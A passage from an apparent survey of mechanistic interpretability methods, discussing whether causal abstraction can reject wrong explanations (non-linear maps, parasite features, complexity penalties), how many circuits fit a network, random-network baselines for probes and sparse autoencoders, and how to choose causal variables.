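The remaining dispute is whether a shared theory would predict failures earlier than testing finds them, or with fewer resources. Joshi and colleagues believe it would. Identifiability results specify which assumption to check and what to expect if it fails, so researchers could rule out some failures before deployment. They add that these guarantees hold for models of any size, which could save many experiments.

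When failures are rare, knowing in advance which condition causes them could greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. If a method fails on one case in 100, a tester who draws cases at random needs 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one case in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. A tester who knew the condition could instead write a few cases with that condition by hand.

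There is little evidence so far that theory can supply this knowledge. Identifiability theory explains why the autoencoder probes were not guaranteed to work on new data, but ordinary probes were not either, and researchers had to test both to find out which did better. A broken assumption also does not reliably predict failure, since the sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues scored well on data that probably violated one of its conditions. Checking the conditions can also require knowing which concepts vary in the data, which is often what the researcher is trying to discover. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question whether theory can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

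Researchers can make predictions from a network's internals without a general theory. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. If it holds up, researchers could skip many steering experiments, though the connections predict only whether a feature has an effect, not whether its label is right.

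The pragmatists acknowledge a more basic limit of testing, which is that no one can draw a held-out sample from a model that doesn't exist yet. This matters because they are mainly concerned with future models, which they expect to differ from today's in important ways. Any conclusion about those models rests on an assumption about what will stay the same. A theory could state that assumption precisely, but researchers still couldn't check it until the models existed.

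## Whether causal abstraction can rule out a wrong explanation

Causal abstraction is most useful if it can rule out explanations that get every output right. It ruled out compare-and-pick as an account of the small network that finds the larger of two numbers, but the alignment map in that test assigned whole units to the algorithm's variable. A correct algorithm can fail under such a map and pass once researchers rotate the activations, so a defender of compare-and-pick could ask for a more flexible map too.

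*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The map between the network and the variables supplies that part of the claim, so researchers' ability to reject an explanation depends on which maps they allow.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from running other inputs, as in an interchange intervention. It has five assumptions:

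1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some state of the layer leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
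5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second, ignoring rounding. The third can fail when a language model's last layer is too narrow for each word in its vocabulary to be a possible top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

The small network shows how the proof works. Let the inputs be whole numbers from 1 to 10.

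1. Give each input a label, such as 305 for (3, 5) and 702 for (7, 2). The map turns the activations for (3, 5), which are 0, 2 and 8, into three copies of the label: (305, 305, 305).
2. Let the first copy stand for C, the variable that records whether the first number is larger. Anyone who knows the label can work out C.
3. Patch the first copy from (7, 2) into (3, 5). The result is (702, 305, 305), a mixture that no ordinary input produces. The map can therefore translate it back into any activations that are still unused.
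4. Compare-and-pick predicts an output of 3 for this patch. Choose activations that give 3, such as Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = 1 and Y₃ = 4, since (1 + 1 + 4) / 2 = 3.
5. Do the same for every other mixture, with different activations each time so that the map stays invertible.

Y₁ and Y₂ are never both positive for a real input, which leaves infinitely many unused states for each output, enough for all 9,900 mixtures. Compare-and-pick now agrees with the network on all 10,000 combinations of base and source. For a deeper network, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare units to carry information forward.

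The network hasn't changed. The comparison takes place in the map, because whoever fills in its 9,900 entries has to run compare-and-pick to choose the activations. With no limit on the map, causal abstraction can reject only algorithms that give wrong outputs, which an ordinary test would also catch.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: ones that select whole units, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

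The first experiment used hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. When the map was limited to rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher might have taken this as evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. With the flexible map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer.

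Another algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the rest in one step, scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the first object but that the flexible map was too small to use it. So a search can still fail to fit an algorithm, but the cause may be a limitation of the search.

The researchers then tried untrained networks with random weights. On the hierarchical equality task, the most flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

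The language-model task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the answer is "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, had learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with all of them. With random weights, models of every size scored 100% on alignment. The two smallest models fitted the algorithm less well after training than before, perhaps because training had confined their activations to a few directions.

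The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they violate the fifth assumption. When the base and the source are the same text, the model still gives its own wrong answer. The perfect scores must therefore come from tests in which the two texts differed. Checking whether the model can do the task without patching would expose this kind of false success, but it wouldn't help with compare-and-pick, where the network does the task perfectly.

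The results during training are more encouraging. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy. Training made the variable easier to find, so a good fit with a simple map is some evidence about what the model has learned.

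### A simple map can mislead too

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a wrong explanation that doesn't require an elaborate map. Its example uses abstract variables, but it also works with the restaurant reviews. Suppose a network copies the quality of the food into a hidden unit h, outputs h as its rating, and ignores the service. In every review considered, the food and service are either both good (1) or both bad (0).

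Someone now proposes that service determines h, and h determines the rating. Setting h to 1 in a bad review raises the rating to 1, as this explanation predicts, and the explanation also passes every other permitted test. But for a review with good food and bad service, the explanation predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Changing the service alone would have revealed the mistake, but it would have created a review outside the agreed set.

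One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any explanation that holds on a finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one other input. The post's author agreed, but said the main problem was that the explanation gives the wrong cause even for the original reviews, not that it might fail to generalise.

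Another commenter suggested adding an explicit condition to the explanation, here "food and service are equal". The author accepted that this would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, since the network never uses the service. The condition is still worth stating, because it lets readers see that the evidence could not have separated food from service.

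### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is enough to reject compare-and-pick. Under a linear map, patching changes the small network's output by

change = u₁ΔY₁ + u₂ΔY₂ + u₃ΔY₃

where Δ is the source's value minus the base's, and the constants u depend on the map. According to compare-and-pick, every source whose first number is larger should have the same effect on a given base. Replacing the source (7, 2) with (8, 3) changes only Y₃, so u₃ must be 0. Replacing it with (8, 2) changes Y₁ as well, so u₁ must be 0. Sources whose second number is larger give u₂ = 0 in the same way. The patch then never changes the output, although the algorithm sometimes requires a change, so no linear map gives a perfect score.

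The restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. When they wrote *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, although some features need more than one dimension and small recurrent networks use curved representations. Where the assumption is false, the restriction will reject correct explanations.

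Causal abstraction also fails to rule out some wrong explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes maps that join two unrelated directions, one carrying some information and one controlling the output. In the paper's example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, which never happens in English.

A toy version has two activations, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. The second, n, is −1 for both because both are singular, and the network outputs "are" whenever n is positive. Suppose we describe the state by g and n − g instead of g and n. For "the man", n − g = 0, so patching in g from "the woman" while holding n − g fixed gives g = 1 and n = 1, and the network outputs "are". The patch makes gender appear to affect number only because of the choice of coordinates,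 since the network has no connection between them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps that are not allowed to enlarge any vector. This rule would exclude these coordinates but not rotations. In the toy example, a 45-degree rotation raises n only to 0, which isn't enough to change the verb. But if g were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the same rotation would raise n to 2.

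Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that such maps exist whenever the two directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, with stricter conditions for rotations. (Their proof also needs the network to match the algorithm on ordinary inputs, which isn't among the listed assumptions. Patching "the woman" into itself changes nothing, so the network still writes "is".)

Gender is an implausible explanation of verb number, but the researchers also found a parasite that looked reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find such a variable using rotations alone, but they could when they followed a rotation with a free linear transformation of just two coordinates.

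Two further results count against the carry variable. Removing those two coordinates left the model 98.8% accurate, so it hardly needed them for addition, though other components may have compensated. The researchers also trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries in this way. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

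Researchers disagree about what counts as a spurious feature. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, which combined a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe parasites that don't depend on such directions. They object that the network doesn't normally connect the two directions, which is harder to establish than whether a direction is inactive.

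### Penalising complicated maps

Another option is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. The map that made compare-and-pick fit needs 9,900 arbitrary entries, whereas sum-and-difference needs only Y₁ + Y₂ and Y₃. Any reasonable penalty for complexity would favour sum-and-difference.

Most cases are closer, and researchers then have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. They had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They are inclined to trust linear maps in the Pythia experiment because the scores followed the model's own performance, but admit they can't justify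 this formally.

Comparing the trained model with an untrained control avoids some of the difficulty. If a two-layer map fits the trained model perfectly and the untrained one badly, the map alone can't explain the difference. This assumes that networks store the variables they use more simply than information they merely contain. The carry parasite shows that the assumption can fail, because its map has only four more adjustable numbers than a rotation, so a penalty on complexity would barely affect it.

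### Requiring success on new inputs

The table of 9,900 entries has no entry for the inputs 12 and 4. More generally, the theorem guarantees that some map fits the known inputs, but not that researchers can learn a map from some inputs and apply it to others. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the flexible map's score fell sharply. Yet maps for untrained models had passed on held-out sentences whose names had appeared in training. A test on unseen inputs can therefore be weak or strong, depending on how much those inputs differ from the training inputs.

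Geiger, Harding and Icard rely mainly on this reply and connect it to an older argument in philosophy. Putnam and Searle objected that implementing a computation would be trivial if it required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Chalmers answered that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The new theorem is more troubling than the original objection because its maps respect causal structure and still fit every algorithm.

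Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps, and if the class is unlimited, the network implements every algorithm. They add that even a strange map provides real control over the network. This is true of the small network, where setting the activations to 1, 1 and 4 produces a 3. But anyone who can set the three activations could produce a 3 without knowing about compare-and-pick.

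Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a true claim of implementation becomes a good explanation when it helps to predict what a system will do in new situations or after further training. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the two answers, the same ability should extend to arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. The three authors cite evidence from Huang and colleagues that this works for language models too. Variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether models would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging a price in Turkish lira.

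This is the best reply to the LessWrong puzzle, since one review with good food and bad service would refute the service explanation. But researchers have to know to try such a review. The commenter's construction also shows that no finite set of tests can guarantee success on the next input.

Parasites can also pass tests on new inputs. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a sentence control whether Llama labelled the sentence positive or negative. The training sentences used words such as "movie" and "meal", and the test sentences used new ones such as "concert" and "breakfast". On average, the patch still made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label. The map had learned that Llama's activations separate food from entertainment and that another direction controls the label. These facts about the activations are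 general, but they don't mean that Llama judges sentiment by topic.

### Bringing in independent theory

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose using established theories of language to decide in advance which maps are plausible. They argue that the search for maps is otherwise almost unconstrained, and use examples from phonology (the sound patterns of a language) and morphology (the structure of its words) to show what falsifiable limits might look like.

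We can use linguistics to rule out a variable that makes English verbs agree with gender. Arithmetic is less helpful with the carry variable, because carrying is the method textbooks teach. Theory is good for ruling out implausible hypotheses, but a wrong hypothesis that people take seriously usually has some theory behind it. The proposal also assumes that a network divides up a task as the theory does, but the network might divide it differently.

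### Which limits reject which mistakes

Each limit excludes some wrong explanations and leaves others:

| Limit | Compare-and-pick with a table of 9,900 entries | The carry parasite | The service explanation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps only | Rejected | Accepted, unless only rotations are allowed | Accepted | The network stores its variables linearly |
| Penalty for complexity | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Variables that the network uses need simpler maps |
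| Success on new inputs | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected if food and service differ in some reviews | The new inputs differ from the old ones in the ways that matter |
| Independent theory | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, unless the theory excludes service | The network divides the task up as the theory does |

Of the possible limits on the maps, only allowing nothing but rotations rules out the carry parasite, and that limit could also exclude genuine variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest looking at the shape of the feature instead. They set its two coordinates to many values and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, ordinary sentences lay in the region that produces the matching verb, so the direction that separated the inputs also controlled the output. For the parasites, ordinary inputs lay in a region where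 the output stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that controlled the output.

A right angle is only a warning sign, since two unrelated directions can also lie at other angles. But researchers can also remove the feature to see whether the model needs it, and try to fit an absurd algorithm with the same kind of map, as they did with the carry variable. All three checks counted against the carry variable, even though it had passed the interchange test.

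## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation and its variables

More than one explanation of a behaviour can pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. It calls a behaviour's explanation identifiable if only one candidate passes.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

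Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. An explanation had to specify an algorithm made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the units that compute each gate.

Méloux and colleagues used both search methods that researchers use on larger networks. In the circuit-first search, they deleted parts of the network, kept any remainder that still got every answer right, and looked for gates that fitted the activations of its units. In the algorithm-first search, they started from an algorithm for XOR and looked for units that matched its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

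| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that give every answer correctly | 85 |
| Ways of assigning gates to the units of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Ways of locating two hand-picked algorithms in the network with perfect IIA | 159 |

Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one gate assignment, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few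 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. The paper's appendix lists all 24 gate assignments for one circuit. In some of them, one first-layer unit stands for "not both inputs are true", its neighbour stands for "neither input is true", and a unit in the next layer either combines the two with OR or copies the first. The labels "OR" and "copy" disagree only when the first unit is false and its neighbour is true. That would require both inputs to be true and both to be false, so only a patch could create that state. If we count assignments that agree on all real inputs as one, the 24 reduce to six.

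The six explanations differ in where they set the threshold between true and false. Each hidden unit's activation falls into one range when no input is true, another when one is, and a third when both are. The threshold can go on either side of the middle range, so the first unit can be read as computing "not both" or "neither". A three-valued variable for the number of true inputs would make this choice unnecessary, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued variables. In this circuit, then, the rival explanations all describe the same activations and result from the restriction to two-valued variables.

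### Several circuits for one task

The 85 circuits, by contrast, contain different units and connections. They have passed only a test of sufficiency, which redundant routes also pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is true if either unit is. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass the test. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but doesn't decide between A and B.

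If we set B to true while the input is false, the network outputs true, but the explanation that contains only A predicts false. Likewise, setting A to true refutes the explanation that contains only B. Only the explanation with both routes remains, so the original tie came from using too few kinds of intervention. Dropping questions can never narrow the choice, because an explanation that answers every question correctly also answers any subset of them correctly.

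In a language model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the routes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions in three small models. The answer to one question is "Scar", and the intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz picked 12 units for each question and overwrote each of their 4,096 subsets with values from a question about the first step alone.

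Overwriting the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random units never did. Overwriting only a few of the group's units was often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common each changed the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested again.

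In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 for completing the sentences about John and Mary, then searched for a rival with a penalty on every connection it shared with the first. Each circuit gave the right answer every time when the researchers zeroed everything else. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

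Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in GPT-2 and that each supports the task independently. But when they remove the first circuit, accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the second circuit and the rest of the network remain in place. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when other connections are inactive. The experiment shows that different parts of GPT-2 can do the task in isolation, but not that they do it independently in the intact model.

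The number of mechanisms also depends on what counts as one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters as interchangeable members of a single equivalence class. It also matters whether circuits are made of whole components or single neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, component circuits recurred across examples of a task but were much the same for different tasks, while neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied between examples.

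Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest accounting for all the network's states, giving a causal reason for every omission, and combining several kinds of test, though they accept that a unique one may still be unattainable.

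The pragmatic reply works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about whatever the user plans to do. Suppose a safety team wants to disable a behaviour that has two redundant routes, A and B. An explanation that includes only A predicts the model's ordinary outputs perfectly, but the behaviour will continue after the team deletes A, because B still produces it.

### Explanations of random networks

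In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for AI. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights using maps of important inputs, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches. They have also obtained them using causal abstraction when the alignment map is flexible enough.

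The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer and how much weight each has (μ), which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure the error (D). The best explanation e has the smallest average error:

L(e) = E over q ∼ μ of D( true answer to q, answer that e gives )

If the questions are interchange interventions, and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then IIA is 1 − L(e). The explanation is identifiable if no other candidate does equally well, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several tie, the researchers should report all of them. They should also report their uncertainty and compare the result with an explicit alternative, such as the same network with random weights:

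p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks. Twenty are enough for p to fall below 0.05, because the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

The paper applies this test to probes. Probes trained to detect sentiment in each layer of BERT all did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. If a probe beats guessing but not the random versions, the layer still contains the information, because much of it is already available from the words and random layers pass it on. The comparison with random versions shows what training added.

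Researchers therefore need to choose the alternative to suit the claim they are testing. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 of its units reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. Filling the 12 units with their values from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because they had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on these units, but they held nothing specific to Paris or any other capital, which zeroing alone would not have shown.

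Sparse autoencoders often look little better than random alternatives. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models and on randomised copies of the same models. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words activated it. In many settings, it did about as well on features from the random networks as on those from the trained ones. But features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers.

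Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, the features' directions were not entirely random, since each could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in the network would typically have about 0.02.

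Their experiment on synthetic data is more damaging. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations, and the fourth recovered 43% of the features.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

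An explanation that beats a random network may not be the only one that does. For example, the distance and signed-difference algorithms for finding the larger of two numbers, which IIA couldn't separate, could both pass this test.

### Choosing the variables

Causal inference can begin only after someone has defined the variables. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point in 2016 about whether obesity causes death. The answer depends on how people would have avoided obesity, since diet, surgery and illness all reduce weight but have different effects on health. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies the intervention, which causal inference can't do.

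"Honesty" in a language model has the same problem. A researcher can state exactly which activations they overwrote without settling whether honesty means saying only true things or also admitting ignorance. To decide whether the patch made the model more honest, somebody has to compare the outputs with an idea of honesty that came from outside the network. Unsupervised methods also require such judgements, because researchers still choose the data, the penalty and the number of features.

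Researchers can accept all this and still do causal research. They can define each variable in words, use a fixed language model to label whether each text has the property, check a sample of the labels by hand, and publish the procedure so that others can dispute it.

The argument is right about where variables come from, but that doesn't make every choice equally good, because evidence can count against a variable after someone has chosen it. Total cholesterol, for example, is clearly defined, but it failed as a cause of heart disease because raising it had no single effect.

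The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a rule, known as proportionality, that a cause should include everything that makes a difference to the effect and nothing that doesn't. This rule also counts against variables that are too narrow. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson card. Crimson was enough to make it peck, but scarlet would have worked just as well, so "red" is the better cause by this rule. "Coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue.

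Proportionality can sometimes choose between variables with equal IIA, but only after a researcher has said what they want to explain. In the network that finds the larger number, swapping the inputs 3 and 5 reverses the sign of their difference without changing the output. The distance between the inputs is therefore a better cause of the output than their signed difference, and a researcher who wants to know why the output is 5 should choose it. But the hidden units do store the sign, because Y₁ is positive only when the first number is larger, so a researcher who wants to know what those units store should choose the signed difference.

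Whether the evidence can single out one explanation also depends on which alternatives researchers have tested. If a pigeon has seen only crimson and blue cards, "crimson" and "red" fit its behaviour equally well.

Joshi and colleagues include this dependence on testing in their definition of identifiability. They give the example of two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what a researcher can recover from a network depends on the available interactions. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if they behave identically under every interaction the researcher can carry out, and they don't assume that the network has one true set of variables. In the XOR circuit, "OR" and "copy" would be equivalent for anyone who could change only the inputs, but not for someone who could patch the units.

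This seems to be the best answer to the charge that the choice of variables is subjective. People who disagree about variables can run an experiment that would distinguish their choices, if there is one. If there isn't, the choice doesn't affect anything they can do with the network. They still have to agree, however, on which experiments matter.

### Learning variables from behaviour

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues try to derive the variables from what changes a model's behaviour. In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For middle-income occupations, such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men than for women. This gives four groups of responses. A concept separates two groups if changing it can move the model's response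 from one group to the other and changing any other single concept can't. Occupation separates lawyers from painters, and gender separates male accountants from female ones.

The method compresses the activations into a few numbers that predict the group. Goyal and colleagues prove that, if the concepts affect the behaviour in a log-linear way, these numbers contain the true concepts up to an affine transformation, so the concepts may be mixed together and shifted. They then require during training that, for each pair of groups, some examples differ in only one number. If every concept separates at least one pair of groups, the method then recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

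The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with two concepts, which they designed to satisfy their assumptions. The learned numbers had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for methods without the extra condition. The researchers also applied the method to refusals by a real language model, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption there.

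A researcher doesn't have to name gender or occupation in advance, but does have to sort the model's responses into groups. Suppose there are only two groups, with male accountants in "yes" and female accountants in "no". Changing the occupation can then move a response from "yes" to "no", as when a lawyer becomes a painter, and so can changing an accountant's gender. Since each concept can do this without the other, neither meets the definition. The variables have disappeared because of how the researcher sorted the responses, even though the model hasn't changed.

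### How much ambiguity a task can tolerate

If researchers can rarely recover one exact set of variables, it matters how much ambiguity they can accept. Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that editing needs more exact recovery than steering is part of a ranking that also includes classification:

| Task | Ambiguity it can tolerate | Example with the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Any affine transformation of the concepts | Food, service and language are all mixed together |
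| Steering | Mixing within a group of related concepts | Food and service are mixed with each other but not with language |
| Editing one piece of knowledge | Only a change of order or scale | Each concept is separate |

They offer this as a research question and don't test it, but simple arithmetic supports the general idea. Suppose a method recovers the earlier mixed variables, overall quality q = (f + s)/2 and contrast r = (f − s)/2, instead of food and service. Since f = q + r, a linear classifier can detect good food just as well from the mixed variables. But adding to q raises both food and service, which is fine for making a review more favourable but not for praising the food alone.

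The ranking changes if the researcher has other information. If two reviews differ by 2 in food and are otherwise the same, their values of q and r each differ by 1. Adding 1 to both q and r in any other review raises f by 2 and leaves s unchanged. A researcher with one pair of examples that differ in a single concept can therefore steer that concept, even though the method recovered only a mixture, as long as the network stores the concepts linearly. Classification can also be harder than the table suggests. For example, the earlier probe for good food could have learned to detect good service instead.

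Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues provide a rough test of whether editing requires more exact recovery than classification. If it does, partly random autoencoders should fall further behind fully trained ones on editing than on classification. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders on classification from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. They did worse only on classification, which is supposed to tolerate the most ambiguity. This is evidence against the ranking, but it is weak because nobody knows how well the fully trained autoencoders had recovered the concepts, and the editing test may have been too easy.

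Other research on editing suggests the same thing. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that using patching to locate a fact in a language model didn't predict which layers were best to edit. An edit can evidently succeed without changing the place where the model normally stores the fact, though it may then fail when someone rephrases the question. The amount of ambiguity that is acceptable therefore depends on how widely the edit has to work, and no single requirement covers all editing.

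### Different variables in one framework

Two researchers can compare results even if they describe a network with different variables. In the earlier steering example, the rating is 3 + f + s/2. A review in which the food and service are both good (f = s = 1) gets 4.5 stars, and a version with bad food (f = −1, s = 1) gets 2.5. One researcher uses food and service as variables, the other uses quality and contrast, and both patch values from the bad-food version into the first review.

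| Variables patched | New rating | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.5 | 2 |
| Overall quality | 3 | 1.5 |
| Contrast | 4 | 0.5 |
| Food and service together | 2.5 | 2 |
| Quality and contrast together | 2.5 | 2 |

They agree that the two-dimensional subspace carries the whole effect of the change in food. The results for single variables differ because the researchers made different interventions, and each result is correct.

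The causal and mechanistic traditions can share a framework in the same way. Researchers in both can state their estimands, interventions and equivalence classes without using the same variables, and they can check whether changing the text has the same effect as patching the subspace that is supposed to carry the changed content. A claim that connects the two traditions needs a more precise match between their variables. To say that the network lowered the rating because of the food rather than the service, a researcher needs an alignment map that separates the two, or at least a pair of reviews that differ only in what they say about the food. A map of the whole subspace is enough to say that the rating depended on what the diner wrote about the dinner.
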